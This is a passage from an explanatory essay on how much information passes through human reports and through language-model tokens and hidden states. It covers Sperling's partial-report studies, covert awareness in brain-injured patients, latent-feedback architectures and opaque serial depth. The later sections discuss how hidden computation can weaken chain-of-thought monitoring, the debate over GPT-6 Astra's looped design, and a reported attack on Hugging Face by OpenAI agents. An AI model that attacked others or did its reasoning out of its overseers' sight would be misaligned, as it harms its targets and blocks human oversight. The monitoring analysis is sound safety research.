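This estimate treats every combination of positions as equally likely, which is the same mistake as counting the keys on a keyboard. Someone who knows where a walker's left knee was a tenth of a second ago can predict fairly well where it is now and make a good guess about the right knee, so the true rate of unpredictable movement could be lower than 465. It could also be higher, because 10 positions per group is a coarse description.

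Even precise measurements of movement can show a low information rate. Zheng and Meister analysed recordings of a tethered fly that tried to turn as its surroundings rotated. The force of its turning carried only 0.62 bits per second about the rotation, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in a fly's visual system carries about this kind of stimulus. They acknowledge that this figure covers only one dimension of flight and that a freely moving fly might do better.

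The two sides seem to disagree more about what to measure than about people's abilities. People probably choose among task-relevant outcomes at something like 10 bits per second, while their bodies make many other adjustments that don't affect their score on the task. An observer with good cameras could learn from those adjustments too, so 10 bits per second isn't a limit on how much someone's behaviour can reveal about their brain.

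Zheng and Meister also say that people are under an illusion when they feel that their inner life is much richer than they can express. If so, Sloman and Chrisley's bandwidth argument for partly ineffable experience would have little to explain. But the rates don't support Zheng and Meister's claim, because the calculation counted only information that affected the person's response in each task and would have missed any other information in their mind.

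Zheng and Meister's evidence about vision is more relevant. People feel that a whole scene is sharp and colourful, although their vision loses detail a few degrees from the centre of gaze. Zheng and Meister also suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene around them, which people do badly. However, the guests may forget parts of the scene while they are talking, so testing what they saw requires a method that doesn't depend on their remembering it long enough to describe it.

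### Sperling's partial-report experiment

In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, the psychologist George Sperling (1960) noted that people who glimpse a group of letters often insist that they saw more than they can remember afterwards. He tested this claim with five observers.

In one version, Sperling showed a card with three rows of four letters and numbers for a twentieth of a second. When he asked for the whole card, observers wrote down an average of 4.3 of the 12 symbols in the right places. They got about as many right with other arrangements of six or more letters. Longer exposures made no systematic difference, even at half a second.

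Sperling then asked for only one row. A high, middle or low tone, starting as the light went off, signalled which row to report. The tones came in random order, so observers could not know which row to report while the card was visible. They correctly reported about three of the row's four symbols. Sperling treated the row as a random sample of the card and multiplied by three, which gave an estimate that 9.1 of the 12 symbols were available on average.

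Lucky guesses about the tone don't explain this result. An observer who looked only at the top row and memorised all four symbols would score four when the tone was high and zero otherwise. Her average would be 4/3, and multiplying by three would give an estimate of four symbols, not nine. Some observers started preparing for a particular row when Sperling delayed the tone, and their errors became concentrated in the other rows. He therefore used larger displays and instructions that encouraged observers to attend to all the rows equally.

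The extra symbols disappeared quickly. When the tone came a second after the card vanished, observers correctly reported only 38 per cent of the symbols in the chosen row, equivalent to 4.6 of the 12 on the card. By then partial report had almost no advantage over whole report. One observer lost most of the extra letters within about a quarter of a second. Whole-report scores were probably low because most of the symbols faded before observers could write them down.

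The full display contained 53.6 bits, of which an average of 40.6 were available when the tone began. The whole report contained about 19 bits. Sperling calls his estimate of the information available at that moment a lower bound, because observers might have done better under slightly different conditions. We can't convert this estimate into a rate by dividing 40.6 bits by a twentieth of a second, because he showed only three or four cards a minute and the experiment provides no evidence that anyone could take in a new card every twentieth of a second. His result is compatible with a slow behavioural rate, but it shows that a slow report can leave out more than half of what a person has briefly taken in.

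### Random questions about a rich state

Sperling compared his method to a school examination. An examiner can estimate how much of a course a student knows by asking a few questions, as long as the student doesn't know them too far in advance. Sampling in this way can measure a state much larger than any single answer.

Take the earlier robot whose monitor registers 1,000 yes-or-no facts. Suppose an experimenter lets it register a new set of facts 400 times, and each time asks about one fact chosen at random. The robot answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it will get half of the unknown facts right, so a fraction $k$ of known facts gives

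$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.9$$

and therefore $k = 0.8$. The robot knows about 800 of the 1,000 facts each time, with a margin of error of about 60. No answer carried more than 1 bit.

The experimenter must choose the question after the state has formed. Otherwise the robot could register only the fact it expected to need. The state must also last until the question arrives, as Sperling's delayed tones showed. Each trial must put the system into a comparable state, though not necessarily an identical one. Moore's observer could identify a machine's exact state by testing several copies of it. Sperling showed a new card on each trial, so he learned only how much observers had available on average.

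Partial report also requires the experimenter to know the right answers. Sperling could check reports against the card. If someone says that their headache has a rich texture, a researcher can ask random questions about it but has nothing to check the answers against. Partial report therefore works well for perception and memory, but much less well for feelings and passing thoughts.

### Does experience overflow report?

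Sperling's results show that information about most of the letters was present. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether the observers consciously saw all those letters before the tone.

Block argued in 2007 that observers briefly shown rows of letters consciously experience the specific shapes of nearly all of them, although only about four letters can enter the limited memory that supports a report. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access, which makes information available for reasoning and report, and concludes that experience "overflows" access. On his account, this explains why observers say they saw all the letters and why they can report any row if they learn soon enough which one to report.

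Block also relied on an experiment by Rogier Landman and colleagues (2003), who showed people eight rectangles, then a second display, and asked whether one rectangle had changed orientation. People could usually keep track of about four rectangles. If a marker pointed to the relevant rectangle between the two displays, they performed as if they had retained most of the eight, even when the marker appeared more than a second after the first display had gone.

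Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett replied in 2011 that the extra information may be unconscious until attention selects it. The tone would then bring the chosen row into consciousness, and the other rows would fade without anyone having experienced their details. Ian Phillips argued in the same year that an event shortly after a stimulus can affect how people experience the stimulus, so we can't assume the experience was complete before the tone. An experiment by Claire Sergent and colleagues (2013) supports this possibility. They briefly showed a faint striped patch and drew attention to its location up to 0.4 seconds after it vanished, which made people more likely to say they had seen the patch.

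Sid Kouider and colleagues suggested that observers see fragments of many letters and fill in the rest from what they expect. Kouider, Vincent de Gardelle and Jérôme Sackur had tested this in 2009 by adding rotated or mirror-reversed letters to displays like Sperling's. Observers often believed that they had seen only real letters. This makes people's statements that they saw everything weaker evidence that they did. It doesn't show that they saw nothing specific in the rows they couldn't report, because people can miss an oddity in something they see quite well.

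Block and his critics disagree about whether information that someone could have reported, but didn't, was already part of their experience. More trials like Sperling's can't settle this, because both sides predict that observers will report about three letters from whichever row the tone selects. Sperling's results are still evidence against dismissing the feeling of having seen more than one can say as a mere illusion, because the observers had taken in more than they could report.

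### Following commands without moving

Sperling's observers could write down some of what they had seen, but a patient with a severe brain injury may understand speech and be unable to make any movement that a doctor can recognise as a response. Neurologists call this cognitive motor dissociation when a brain test shows that the patient responds mentally to commands but a bedside examination finds no movement in response to them.

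Adrian Owen and colleagues described the first widely known case in 2006. Doctors had diagnosed a 23-year-old woman as being in a vegetative state after a traffic accident. People in this state have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. The researchers scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the house activated areas involved in navigation. The researchers could not statistically distinguish her responses from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

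Some neuroscientists objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds and occur in areas that process language. The patient's activity lasted the full 30 seconds of each task, until she was told to rest, and occurred in the areas that people use for imagery. The researchers also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being asked to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in those areas.

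The control group was a single volunteer, and a healthy brain might respond differently from an injured one. So Owen and colleagues overstate the case when they say that automatic processing couldn't possibly explain the result. But the duration and location of the activity do make an automatic response to single words unlikely. The neurologist Lionel Naccache, quoted in The Psychologist, asked why the patient, if she was conscious, made no deliberate movements even though her motor pathways were undamaged.

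Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 2010 by using the same tasks to ask questions. They scanned 54 patients, and five could change their brain activity on command. One of the five answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and walking through a familiar place for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly and gave no clear response to the sixth. The chance of guessing five answers correctly is 1 in 32, and imagery triggered automatically by a word would not have favoured the true answer. He could still answer questions after losing movement, although each answer took several minutes of scanning and conveyed at most 1 bit.

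### How often the tests find a response

We can't tell from those patients how common the condition is. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury*, Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019) tested 104 consecutive unresponsive patients in a single intensive care unit. They repeatedly told each patient to keep opening and closing a hand, and then to stop, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). In 16 patients (15 per cent), a computer program found a consistent difference between the recordings after the two commands, typically four days after the injury.

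These 16 patients recovered more often than the 88 others. Eight of the 16 could follow commands before they left the hospital, compared with 23 of the 88. A year after the injury, 7 of the 16 could look after themselves for eight hours at a time, compared with 12 of the 84 others with known outcomes. The numbers are small, but they suggest the test detected something important about the patients' brains. The results don't show that the patients were conscious during the test, because a less damaged brain might both respond to speech and recover sooner.

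A difference between the recordings could also mean that the brain distinguished the two commands without trying to carry them out. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* separates patients who follow commands from those whose brains process language but who show no further evidence of consciousness. In *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, Claassen warns that a badly designed test or analysis can make interference in the recording look like a brain response.

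The largest study is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, in which Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) combined data on 353 adults from six centres. The tasks included imagining tennis and imagining opening and closing a hand. According to Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious*, the researchers repeated the commands for 15 to 30 seconds and then paused, doing this six to eight times. Of 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded on fMRI, EEG or both.

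Bodien and colleagues' 241 patients included 101 who showed some awareness, for example by following an object with their eyes, but did not follow commands. The tests found a response in 32 of these patients, and in 28 (20 per cent) of the 140 whose behaviour showed no awareness.

The proportion varied from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients in different ways. Many of the patients had survived for months and had access to a specialised research hospital, so the overall figure may not apply to patients elsewhere.

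### What positive and negative results mean

Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. The scans and recordings detected a response in only 43, or 38 per cent. The other 69 results were false negatives, because the tests missed an ability the patients had already demonstrated. In the centres' earlier small studies of healthy volunteers, the tests detected a response in 70 to 100 per cent of participants.

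The misses have several likely causes. The tasks require patients to remember an instruction and concentrate on it for minutes, while a bedside examiner may ask for a single movement. Nicholas Schiff, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he had done the task in the scanner and found it hard. Patients' alertness also fluctuates, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

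A simple model shows how much the threshold matters. Let $q$ be the proportion of unresponsive patients who can follow commands mentally, $s$ the proportion of such patients whom the test detects, and $f$ the proportion of other patients in whom it gives a false positive. The proportion of positive results is then $d = qs + (1-q)f$, so

$$q = \frac{d - f}{s - f}$$

In this study $d$ was 60/241. Suppose $s$ was 43/112, as it was for the patients who followed commands at the bedside. Then $q$ would be about 65 per cent if there were no false positives, about 60 per cent with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and about 27 per cent with a rate of 20 per cent. These aren't reliable estimates, because the test may be more or less sensitive in patients who can't move. But the true proportion could be well above the 25 per cent who tested positive if false positives are as rare as the researchers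 intended.

For an individual patient, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient can follow commands mentally, and that the test detects 38 per cent of such patients and gives a false positive in 5 per cent of the others. A positive result raises the chance to about 88 per cent, while a negative result lowers it only to about 39 per cent.

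Of the 79 unresponsive patients who had both fMRI and EEG, 36 (46 per cent) tested positive, compared with 18 per cent of those who had only fMRI and 13 per cent of those who had only EEG. A second test gives another chance to detect a real response, but also another chance of a false positive. The two methods agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness fluctuated between tests or that the methods measure different things. Another method, which uses light to measure activity near the surface of the brain, may be less demanding. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* used it and found responses in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers and 8 of 23 unresponsive patients.

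A positive scan with no bedside response is evidence of a break somewhere between understanding a command and producing a visible movement. But sometimes the patient does move and the examiner doesn't notice. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* describes a camera system that detected responses without measuring the brain, by tracking very small facial movements after spoken commands. The system detected eye-opening in 30 patients, compared with 25 for clinicians, and detected it 4.1 days earlier than they did.

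## How much a language model passes on with each token it writes

We can calculate how much information a language model's token can carry and how much space its hidden state takes up, because the model's designers choose the size of its vocabulary and of its hidden states. By contrast, nobody knows how much information a human brain holds at one moment.

### The size of a token and of a hidden state

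Take a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each of which occupies 16 bits. One token can carry at most

$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17\ \text{bits}$$

and one hidden state takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Writing out a single hidden state would therefore take about 3,900 tokens. Meanwhile the model would compute a new hidden state at every layer for each of those tokens.

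Tokens usually carry much less than 17 bits because some are far more likely than others. In the earlier example, the three candidate tokens had probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the choice carries about 1.2 bits to someone who knows those probabilities.

Guo and Guo (2026) note in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* that a text of at most $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ can hold at most $(B+1)\log_2|V|$ bits, where the extra 1 allows for texts of different lengths. A chain of thought of up to 1,000 tokens can therefore hold at most about 17,000 bits, or a quarter of the space in one hidden state.

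Models don't always use all the tokens they're allowed. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B read a log of permissions that were granted and withdrawn, and keep a written ledger of the current ones in no more than 256 tokens. After 256 events, its answers from the ledger were no better than chance. Only 8 of the 80 final ledgers mentioned the permission being asked about, even though the ledgers used only 171 tokens. The model had dropped entries it treated as inactive and never restored them.

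### Storage space and information

The 65,536 bits are storage space, and a large amount of storage can contain very little information. For example, 1,000 copies of one photograph can fill a memory card, but the copies after the first add no new information.

An ordinary language model computes its hidden states from the text by fixed rules. For someone who knows the weights, a hidden state therefore can't contain more information than the text that led to it. At the first position there are 128,000 possible tokens, so the hidden state has at most 128,000 possible values and contains at most 17 bits of information, although storing it takes 65,536 bits. After 100 tokens the maximum is about 1,700 bits of information.

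English text contains less information than its tokens could carry. Shannon estimated that English has roughly 1 bit per character, so at about four characters per token, 100 tokens contain about 400 bits. Matching the capacity of one hidden state would take about 16,000 tokens of English.

These are upper limits, and it is hard to measure how much information a hidden state actually retains. A direct calculation divides the range of each number into cells and estimates how often hidden states fall into each combination of cells. Even with two cells per number, 4,096 numbers give $2^{4096}$ combinations, which is too many for this method. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to translate each hidden state into a list of yes-or-no features and reconstruct the state from that list.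 The training penalised poor reconstructions and features that had high entropy or were correlated with each other. They then added up the entropies of the features.

Cho and colleagues first tested their method for estimating entropy on artificial data with a known entropy. Each example was a sum of directions chosen by $r$ coin flips, so the data had $r$ bits of entropy, and the estimates were close to $r$. They then applied the method to Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, using 262,144 passages of text. In each layer, the estimated entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. Higher layers contained more information, and their entropy levelled off after more tokens. The researchers conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it.

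The method can both underestimate and overestimate the information. The yes-or-no features reproduce a hidden state only approximately, so the estimate misses any information in very fine differences. But adding up the features' entropies counts some information twice if the features still depend on each other. The network also has a fixed number of features, which limits how high the estimate can go, so the levelling off may partly come from this limit rather than from the language model.

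### Recovering the text from a hidden state

The levelling off may not mean that the model has lost part of the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a standard language model, different prompts almost always produce different hidden states at the last token. A mapping is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output.

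The theorem assumes a finite context length and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. It also assumes that the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

To prove it, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and consider the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

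$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on paper has no area. The proof gives a choice of weights that separates the two prompts, so $h$ isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. A training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume onto a set with none, so the probability is still zero after training.

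Nikolaou and colleagues also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six language models and found no two with the same hidden state. They built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed hidden state, then does the same for the second, and so on. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 20 × 128,000 = 2.56 million tries, whereas checking whole prompts could take $128{,}000^{20}$. In principle the last hidden state alone is enough, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

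The theorem treats hidden states as exact numbers, but real computers round them. With 16 bits per number, our model has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible hidden states at a given layer. There are more than $2^{66{,}000}$ possible prompts of 3,900 tokens, so some of them must share a hidden state. Nearly all of the possible prompts are random strings that nobody would type. Nikolaou and colleagues also explain that someone could create such collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same internal representation.

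Two hidden states may differ too little to affect anything the model does later, so the theorem is compatible with the estimates for Llama. The theorem also does not cover the step from hidden state to output, where a great many hidden states lead to the same token.

Someone who has the weights and the complete text can recompute the hidden states, however little each token conveys, but still has the difficulty of interpreting them. An ordinary chatbot user doesn't have the weights and may not see all of the text, so they lack the information needed to recompute those states.

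### What the cache keeps between tokens

The written token is only a small part of what a model passes on to its own next step. If each of 32 layers caches 2,048 numbers per position, the cache grows by about a million bits for every token, while the token itself carries at most 17 bits.

However, the cache passes information in only one direction. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, point out that only higher layers can read what a layer produced at an earlier position. At position $t$, layer $\ell$ can use results from the positions and layers in the set

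$$\{(t', \ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

so layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced at earlier positions, but not what layer 11 produced. The top layer's output never enters the cache at all. The model uses it to choose a token and then discards it.

The number of layers in a language model limits how long a calculation it can do without writing anything down. For example, if each step depends on the one before and takes two layers, a 24-layer model can complete at most 12 steps. If it then writes a row of dots instead of its working, the later positions don't help with step 13, because the result of step 12 can't get back to the bottom layer. If it writes that result as a token, the bottom layer receives it at the next position and the model can do another 12 steps.

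### Feeding the hidden state back in

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer gives the top hidden state a way back. The model still samples a token and adds it to the text. But the input to the next step now combines this token with the top hidden state from the step before:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the previous top hidden state, $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the new token, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are tables of learned weights. The function $\sigma$ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The token therefore controls how much of each number gets through. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computation for each token.

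Training a model with feedback is harder because each position needs the result of the one before, while a standard model can process every position in a training text at the same time. Wang and colleagues approximated the feedback by running the whole text through the model two or three times, with each pass using the hidden states from the previous pass, shifted by one position. In one run, three-quarters of the training batches used one pass and the rest used two. The feedback then became unstable when it was repeated more times than in training. Using three passes in 3 per cent of batches made it stable, even over 30 passes.

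The largest experiments used models with about a billion weights and 400 billion tokens of training text. The table gives percentage scores for the version trained with the most computation, after the researchers also trained it to follow instructions. GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests that allow three attempts.

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
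|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 45.7 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

The first two columns are the fairest comparison because they use the same weights. In that comparison, feedback raised every score by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The comparison with the standard model at 400 billion tokens is less fair because the extra passes took as much computation as training a standard model on 600 billion tokens.

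Feedback also often shortened the models' written reasoning on mathematics problems before instruction training, when the prompt contained no worked examples. Wang and colleagues expected this, since a model can keep intermediate results in its hidden states instead of writing them down. The effect was weaker after instruction training or when the prompt contained examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples, which came from ordinary step-by-step writing, taught the model to write everything out again.

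Feedback doesn't let the model do more steps in a row. With or without it, the longest chain of dependent layer computations grows as $TL$ for $L$ layers and $T$ tokens. For 24 layers and 1,000 tokens, the chain is about 24,000 layers long. In a standard model, it must pass through a written token every 24 layers. In the full-bandwidth transformer, it can instead pass through the hidden state, whose 1,536 numbers take up 24,576 bits at 16 bits each.

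Someone with the weights can still recover the hidden states from the text by replaying the answer one token at a time, or approximate them with several passes. An ordinary single pass won't reproduce them. On four answers averaging 420 tokens, three passes reproduced the cache with an error of about 1.2 per cent, and the top-scoring next token was the same at 99.88 per cent of positions. Most of that error is probably rounding, because a single pass that used the recorded hidden states was also off by about 1 per cent.

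A hidden state from below the top layer may be more useful to feed back than the top one. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried feeding back the output of different groups of layers in two models, and in both, a group somewhat below the top worked better. They attribute this to the top layer specialising in predicting the next token, which the next step receives anyway. They then let every part of the network read the deeper results from the previous position. In a model with 4 billion weights, this change raised average accuracy on 17 tests from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent, and the new design beat the full-bandwidth design at all three sizes they tried. If their explanation is right, the middle layers contain useful intermediate results that neither the token nor the top hidden state passes on in full.

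### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a measure of how much a model can compute in sequence without producing anything readable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable node. If written tokens count as interpretable and hidden states don't, the longest path in a standard model is the computation of a single token. In a model that feeds its hidden states back as input, the path can run through the whole answer.

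The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth of DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines its text over many steps instead of writing tokens one after another. Between steps, it passes on numbers as well as tokens. If researchers can't interpret those numbers, the model's depth over 48 steps is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If they can, the figure falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the standard model's.

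In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A step counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce material there that humans can understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must not have since added other kinds of output at that step, such as invented tokens or lists of numbers, or changed the model so that it treats its tokens as another type of data, such as a code for its hidden states. DiffusionGemma's numbers fail this test even if researchers can often interpret them. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such interpretation will keep working as models grow.

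They measure depth as the number of elementary operations that must happen one after another, where each operation combines two 32-bit values. They also cap the total number of operations at $10^{26}$. Without some cap, a gigantic lookup table like Block's could replace any calculation with a very short one. For a standard model, the depth is roughly

$$L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

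where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the number of values in a hidden state, $S$ the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs. It can add 4,096 numbers in 12 rounds, since each round halves how many are left.

With 32 layers, 4,096 values and a text of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with written reasoning whose depth was above 17,000. (The figures for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 aren't comparable with this one, because Engels and colleagues count elementary operations differently.)

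Latent feedback greatly increases the depth. For a model like Wang and colleagues', with 24 layers and 1,536 values per hidden state, the formula gives a depth of about 1,800 per token. If feedback runs through a 1,000-token answer, the total depth is about 1.8 million, a hundred times the highest figure for the open models.

Other designs fall in between. Running all of a model's layers several times before each token multiplies the depth by the number of runs. Memories stored as hidden states also increase the depth, unlike notes that a model writes for itself in ordinary text.

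The measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of some long chains of operations that take very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. It also counts a chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, because they wanted a figure that doesn't depend on how training turns out. A low depth therefore means a model has to pass its longer calculations through tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that a reader can follow those tokens or that they describe the calculation faithfully.

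### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the report compared Astra's design with the one in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). That paper's model had 3.5 billion weights and did better with more loops, especially in mathematics and programming. It ran 32 loops on average during training and up to 64 afterwards.

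A looped transformer runs its loops before each token, and it can still write out its reasoning as a series of tokens. A model that runs 32 layers twice has about the same opaque depth as one that runs 64 different layers once. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, misleadingly describes the final answer as a looped transformer's only output in natural language.

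Before OpenAI responded, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the design was potentially reckless. He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several other experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard.

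Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4." He also said that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and getting harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

If Pachocki is measuring the longest path between readable tokens, his statement rules out anything like latent feedback through a whole answer, which would multiply the depth by hundreds or thousands. His statement does allow a smaller increase. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. They also note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, and say that the cause is unclear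 but greater depth may have contributed.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, objected that Astra might have a "dial" for the number of loops, which OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. Adding layers to an ordinary model after training takes further work. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that a depth limit in the hundreds would be "a fake bound," because experts on circuit complexity had told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. This seems a stronger objection to relying on depth limits in general than to Astra in particular, since many ordinary models already have close to a hundred layers or more.

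Outsiders can't inspect Astra's architecture, but they can test how much it computes without writing. One tester gave OpenAI's models long chains of simple arithmetic, such as subtracting one variable from another and using the result in the next line, and checked that they had written no reasoning before answering. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as the next-best OpenAI model before its success rate fell to 50 per cent, and about seven times as many as GPT-4. But Astra could sometimes predict the result without working through every step, and its lead fell to about a factor of three with operations that made such shortcuts harder.

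These results don't contradict Pachocki. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning, measured by how long they take a human. By that estimate, doubling the layers would multiply that length by about six. But the estimate has several confounders, and human working time isn't the same as the number of arithmetic steps. Better training could also explain part of Astra's lead, because a model may learn to fit more steps into the same layers.

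OpenAI hasn't published how many loops Astra uses or whether it can run more than it normally does. GPT-4's depth is also secret, so outsiders can't turn "within a factor of two" into a number. The most important missing detail may be how Astra's cache works. In one version of Geiping and colleagues' design, different loops share a cache, so an early loop at one position can read what a late loop produced at the previous position. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, however few loops the model runs for each one. Pachocki didn't say whether his figure covers one token or a whole answer. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

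## Experiments that track information from hidden state to answer

A token's bandwidth limits how much information can reach a reader but doesn't determine which information does. Researchers can investigate which information gets through by choosing a fact that a model should have picked up, such as the colour of an object in a picture, and training probes to predict it at successive stages of the computation. If a probe can predict the fact from the hidden states but not from the logits, the readout has either dropped the fact or left it in a form the probe can't use.

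### Details that nobody asked about

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple did this in *What do your logits know?* (2026) with three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They used artificial scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. For each scene they asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word." The answer carries at most 1 bit, while specifying one of eight colours takes 3 bits.

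The table shows what probes could predict from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The target is the object in the question, and the last column gives the average error in counting the other objects.

| What the probe received | Accuracy on target's colour | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| Logits for all forms of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 1.67 |
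| About as many logits as layers | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nothing (chance) | 0.12 | 2.00 |

The top two logits, which belong to "Yes" and "No", contain almost no usable information about colour, apparently because they depend on whether the object is there and hardly at all on its colour. Two 16-bit numbers have ample room for 3 bits, so narrow bandwidth can't be the whole reason. But when the probe was given about as many logits as the model has layers (30 to 40), it did almost as well as with the hidden state.

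The logits lost more of the information about background details. Using the hidden state reduced the error in counting the other objects by 1.40, while using the same 30 to 40 logits reduced it by only 0.49. The result was similar for photographs. When the question was about something else, a probe on the hidden states could detect whether a photograph contained a person with an accuracy of 0.94. With only the top two logits, accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. It rose to 0.73 with twice as many logits as layers, and to 0.92 with 13 times as many.

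The colour figures partly reflect the wording of the questions, since a question about a "yellow sphere" states the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the properties that a question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes predicted the mentioned properties more accurately, but they also predicted the others well, such as the sphere's size, using only half as many logits as the model has layers.

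The paper overstates two of its results. It describes nearly all the information in the hidden states as almost perfectly readable, but for four properties of Qwen's background objects the accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.87, where chance is 0.5. It also says that even the top two logits accurately reveal how much visual noise the researchers added to an image. These logits reduced the squared error of the probe's estimates by only about a fifth, even though noise often changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" and so should affect them. The logits for all forms of "yes" and "no" reduced the error by 90 per cent.

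Many companies let programmers see the 20 highest logits for each token. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid all the others, the probe's accuracy on colour fell to between 0.37 and 0.48, still three or four times chance. An outsider would also need images with known contents to train the probe. About 100 queries were enough to beat chance, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000.

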